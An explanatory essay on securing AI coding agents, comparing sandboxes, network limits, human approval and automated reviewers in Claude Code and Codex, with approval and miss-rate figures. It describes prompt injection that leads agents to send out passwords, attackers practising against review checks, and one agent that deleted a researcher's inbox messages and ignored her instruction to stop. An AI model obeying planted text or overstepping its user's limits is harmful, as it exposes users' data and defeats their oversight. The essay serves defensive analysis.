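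After refusing an agent's request, the user or a security team would first check what the agent had read shortly before making it. They would also check which actions had already run, because the refused one may not have been the first. If they found planted text, they could start a new session without it. They should also change any passwords or keys that the agent might have sent elsewhere.

Products mostly respond to refusals differently, because their makers want the agent to keep working. When Codex's automatic reviewer refuses an action, OpenAI tells Codex to find a much safer approach or to stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution in more than half of such cases inside OpenAI. Letting the agent continue is sensible if it was only trying too hard to complete its task, but an agent following an attacker's instructions gets another chance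 to carry them out.

A program could let the agent continue after an ordinary refusal, but cut the agent's network access and wait for someone to inspect the session if the refusal suggested planted instructions. This would sometimes interrupt harmless work, but much less often than stopping the agent after every refusal.

### Limits that don't ask the user

Phishing-resistant login protects users from their own mistakes because the device won't authenticate to a fake site, even if the user believes the site is real. The equivalent for agents is a limit that the operating system or the program running the agent enforces without asking the user.

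OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two such limits in Codex. Network access is off by default, and on the user's own computer, a sandbox (a restricted area enforced by the operating system) typically lets the agent change files only in the current project. If planted text tells the agent to send a password file to a strange web address, the command fails and the user has nothing to approve, so habit, exhaustion or confusion can't lead them to allow it.

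Agents often need the internet, so blocking it completely isn't always practical. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's approach for its own staff. Codex can reach the sites it is expected to use, can't reach certain others, and asks the user for approval only when a site is unfamiliar.

A sandbox can also remove most of the harmless requests that make approval a habit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code run commands inside a sandbox without approval reduced its approval requests by 84%.

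These limits must be outside the agent's control. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text that the agent could misread or ignore. In Claude Code, users can write rules that forbid particular actions, and Anthropic says the program enforces them in every mode, including the one that skips confirmation.

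Users set few firm limits when they have the choice. In Yan's experiment, only 16 of the 140 rules people wrote were "never" rules. Those 16 blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, while people approved most of the actions they were asked about. Vendors and administrators therefore probably have to set the most important limits by default.

Phishing-resistant login is an imperfect model for agents because a security key only has to check whether the site's address is correct. An agent's program often has to decide whether an action serves the user's task, which no fixed rule can settle. Deleting a folder, for example, may be what the user asked for in one task and a disaster in another. Rules work well for actions that are nearly always wrong, such as sending passwords to an unknown site, but many dangerous actions are sometimes what the task requires.

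### The move to automated checks

Vendors are increasingly giving these harder decisions to another AI model, which reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced such a check for Claude Code in March 2026 as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a safer alternative to switching off confirmation requests, but warns that it could allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones.

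On 14 August it became the default on several plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is now the default on every plan for people using a recent version in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, though organisations set up to handle US health data still start with manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on three plans the following week.

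OpenAI released its own version, Auto-review, in April 2026. Most of Codex's actions run inside the sandbox, and the reviewer considers only those that need to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It refused seven. In four of those cases Codex found another way, and in three it stopped to ask the user.

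With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI describes automatic approval as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who answers the request and leaves the sandbox's limits in place. 9to5Mac reports, though, that OpenAI at one point chose not to use it with the most powerful version of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, so a high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness.

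### How the check compares with people

Anthropic's tester study allows a direct comparison, because the check and the testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

| Who refused the command | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| The check | 937 | 89.0% |
| At least one of them | 943 | 89.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

Requiring a person's approval as well as the check's would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. The testers refused about 5% of those commands, compared with about 15% of the ones the check caught. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, so adding a person helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent of the check's.

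People in Yan's experiment weren't more careful when an automated check reduced the number of requests, though people might do better if the check left them only a few suspicious ones. It seems safer for the check to block clearly dangerous actions than to ask people to approve them.

In the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was also less common with the automatic check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). The difference is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode. People who chose the check may have worked on different projects or used the agent differently.

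### The case against automated checks

The check's failures matter more as people stop watching. It missed 11% of the commands in the tester study. Anthropic reported that in an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The check did much worse in an independent test with unclear instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission vague, and the check let through 81% of the actions that went too far. They describe this as a different kind of workload, not a contradiction of Anthropic's 17%. They ran the test in April or earlier, before Anthropic made the check the default. Still, the result suggests that the check's reliability depends a lot on how clearly users say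 what they want.

Nearly all the favourable figures come from companies selling these products. Anthropic designed and reported the tester study, and advertises that business customers who use the check submit about 25% more code changes. In OpenAI's own tests, its reviewer refused 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of certain prompt-injection cases. Anthropic hired an outside company, Apollo Research, to attack its check. After Anthropic made improvements, the check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had built the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

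As a rough estimate, in the earlier example of 10,000 agents, users like Anthropic's testers would approve about 1,640 of the least resistant agent's 1,900 harmful requests. A check that stopped 89% would let about 210 through. In the Trajectory Labs test, OpenAI's reviewer let through about 580 per 10,000. Both results are much better than relying on inattentive users, but hundreds of people would still suffer harm.

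An attacker can also install the product and practise against its check repeatedly before using an attack on others, which isn't possible with a particular user. An attack that gets past the check may then work on many people at once, whereas users make more mistakes but don't all make the same ones. OpenAI says its reviewer doesn't guarantee security, because its own testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

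Willison would rather limit what the agent can reach. An agent with no access to the customer database can't delete the data, even if a check wrongly allows the deletion or a tired user approves it. This is the stronger defence where it is practical, but many people use agents because the agents can work with real files, accounts and services.

### What people should still approve

The check's benefit also depends on how careful the user was before. Anthropic said the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. People in the independent experiments caught far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. An expert with time to review a single change to a live system could do better still.

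Anthropic therefore still advises people to review high-stakes changes and sensitive operations themselves rather than rely on the automatic check, which its documentation says "does not guarantee safety". Users can also write rules that make Claude Code ask for approval before particular actions, even when the check is on.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that makes this distinction. Its agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but they must ask before changing files elsewhere in the user's home directory, because that could loosen their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a workflow, the set of computing jobs that makes up an experiment, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

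Some users make a similar distinction. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes Kai, an engineer who uses the automatic check for all the code he writes. When Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out. He answers far fewer requests than he would if he approved every command, and each one concerns something a colleague will see under his name.
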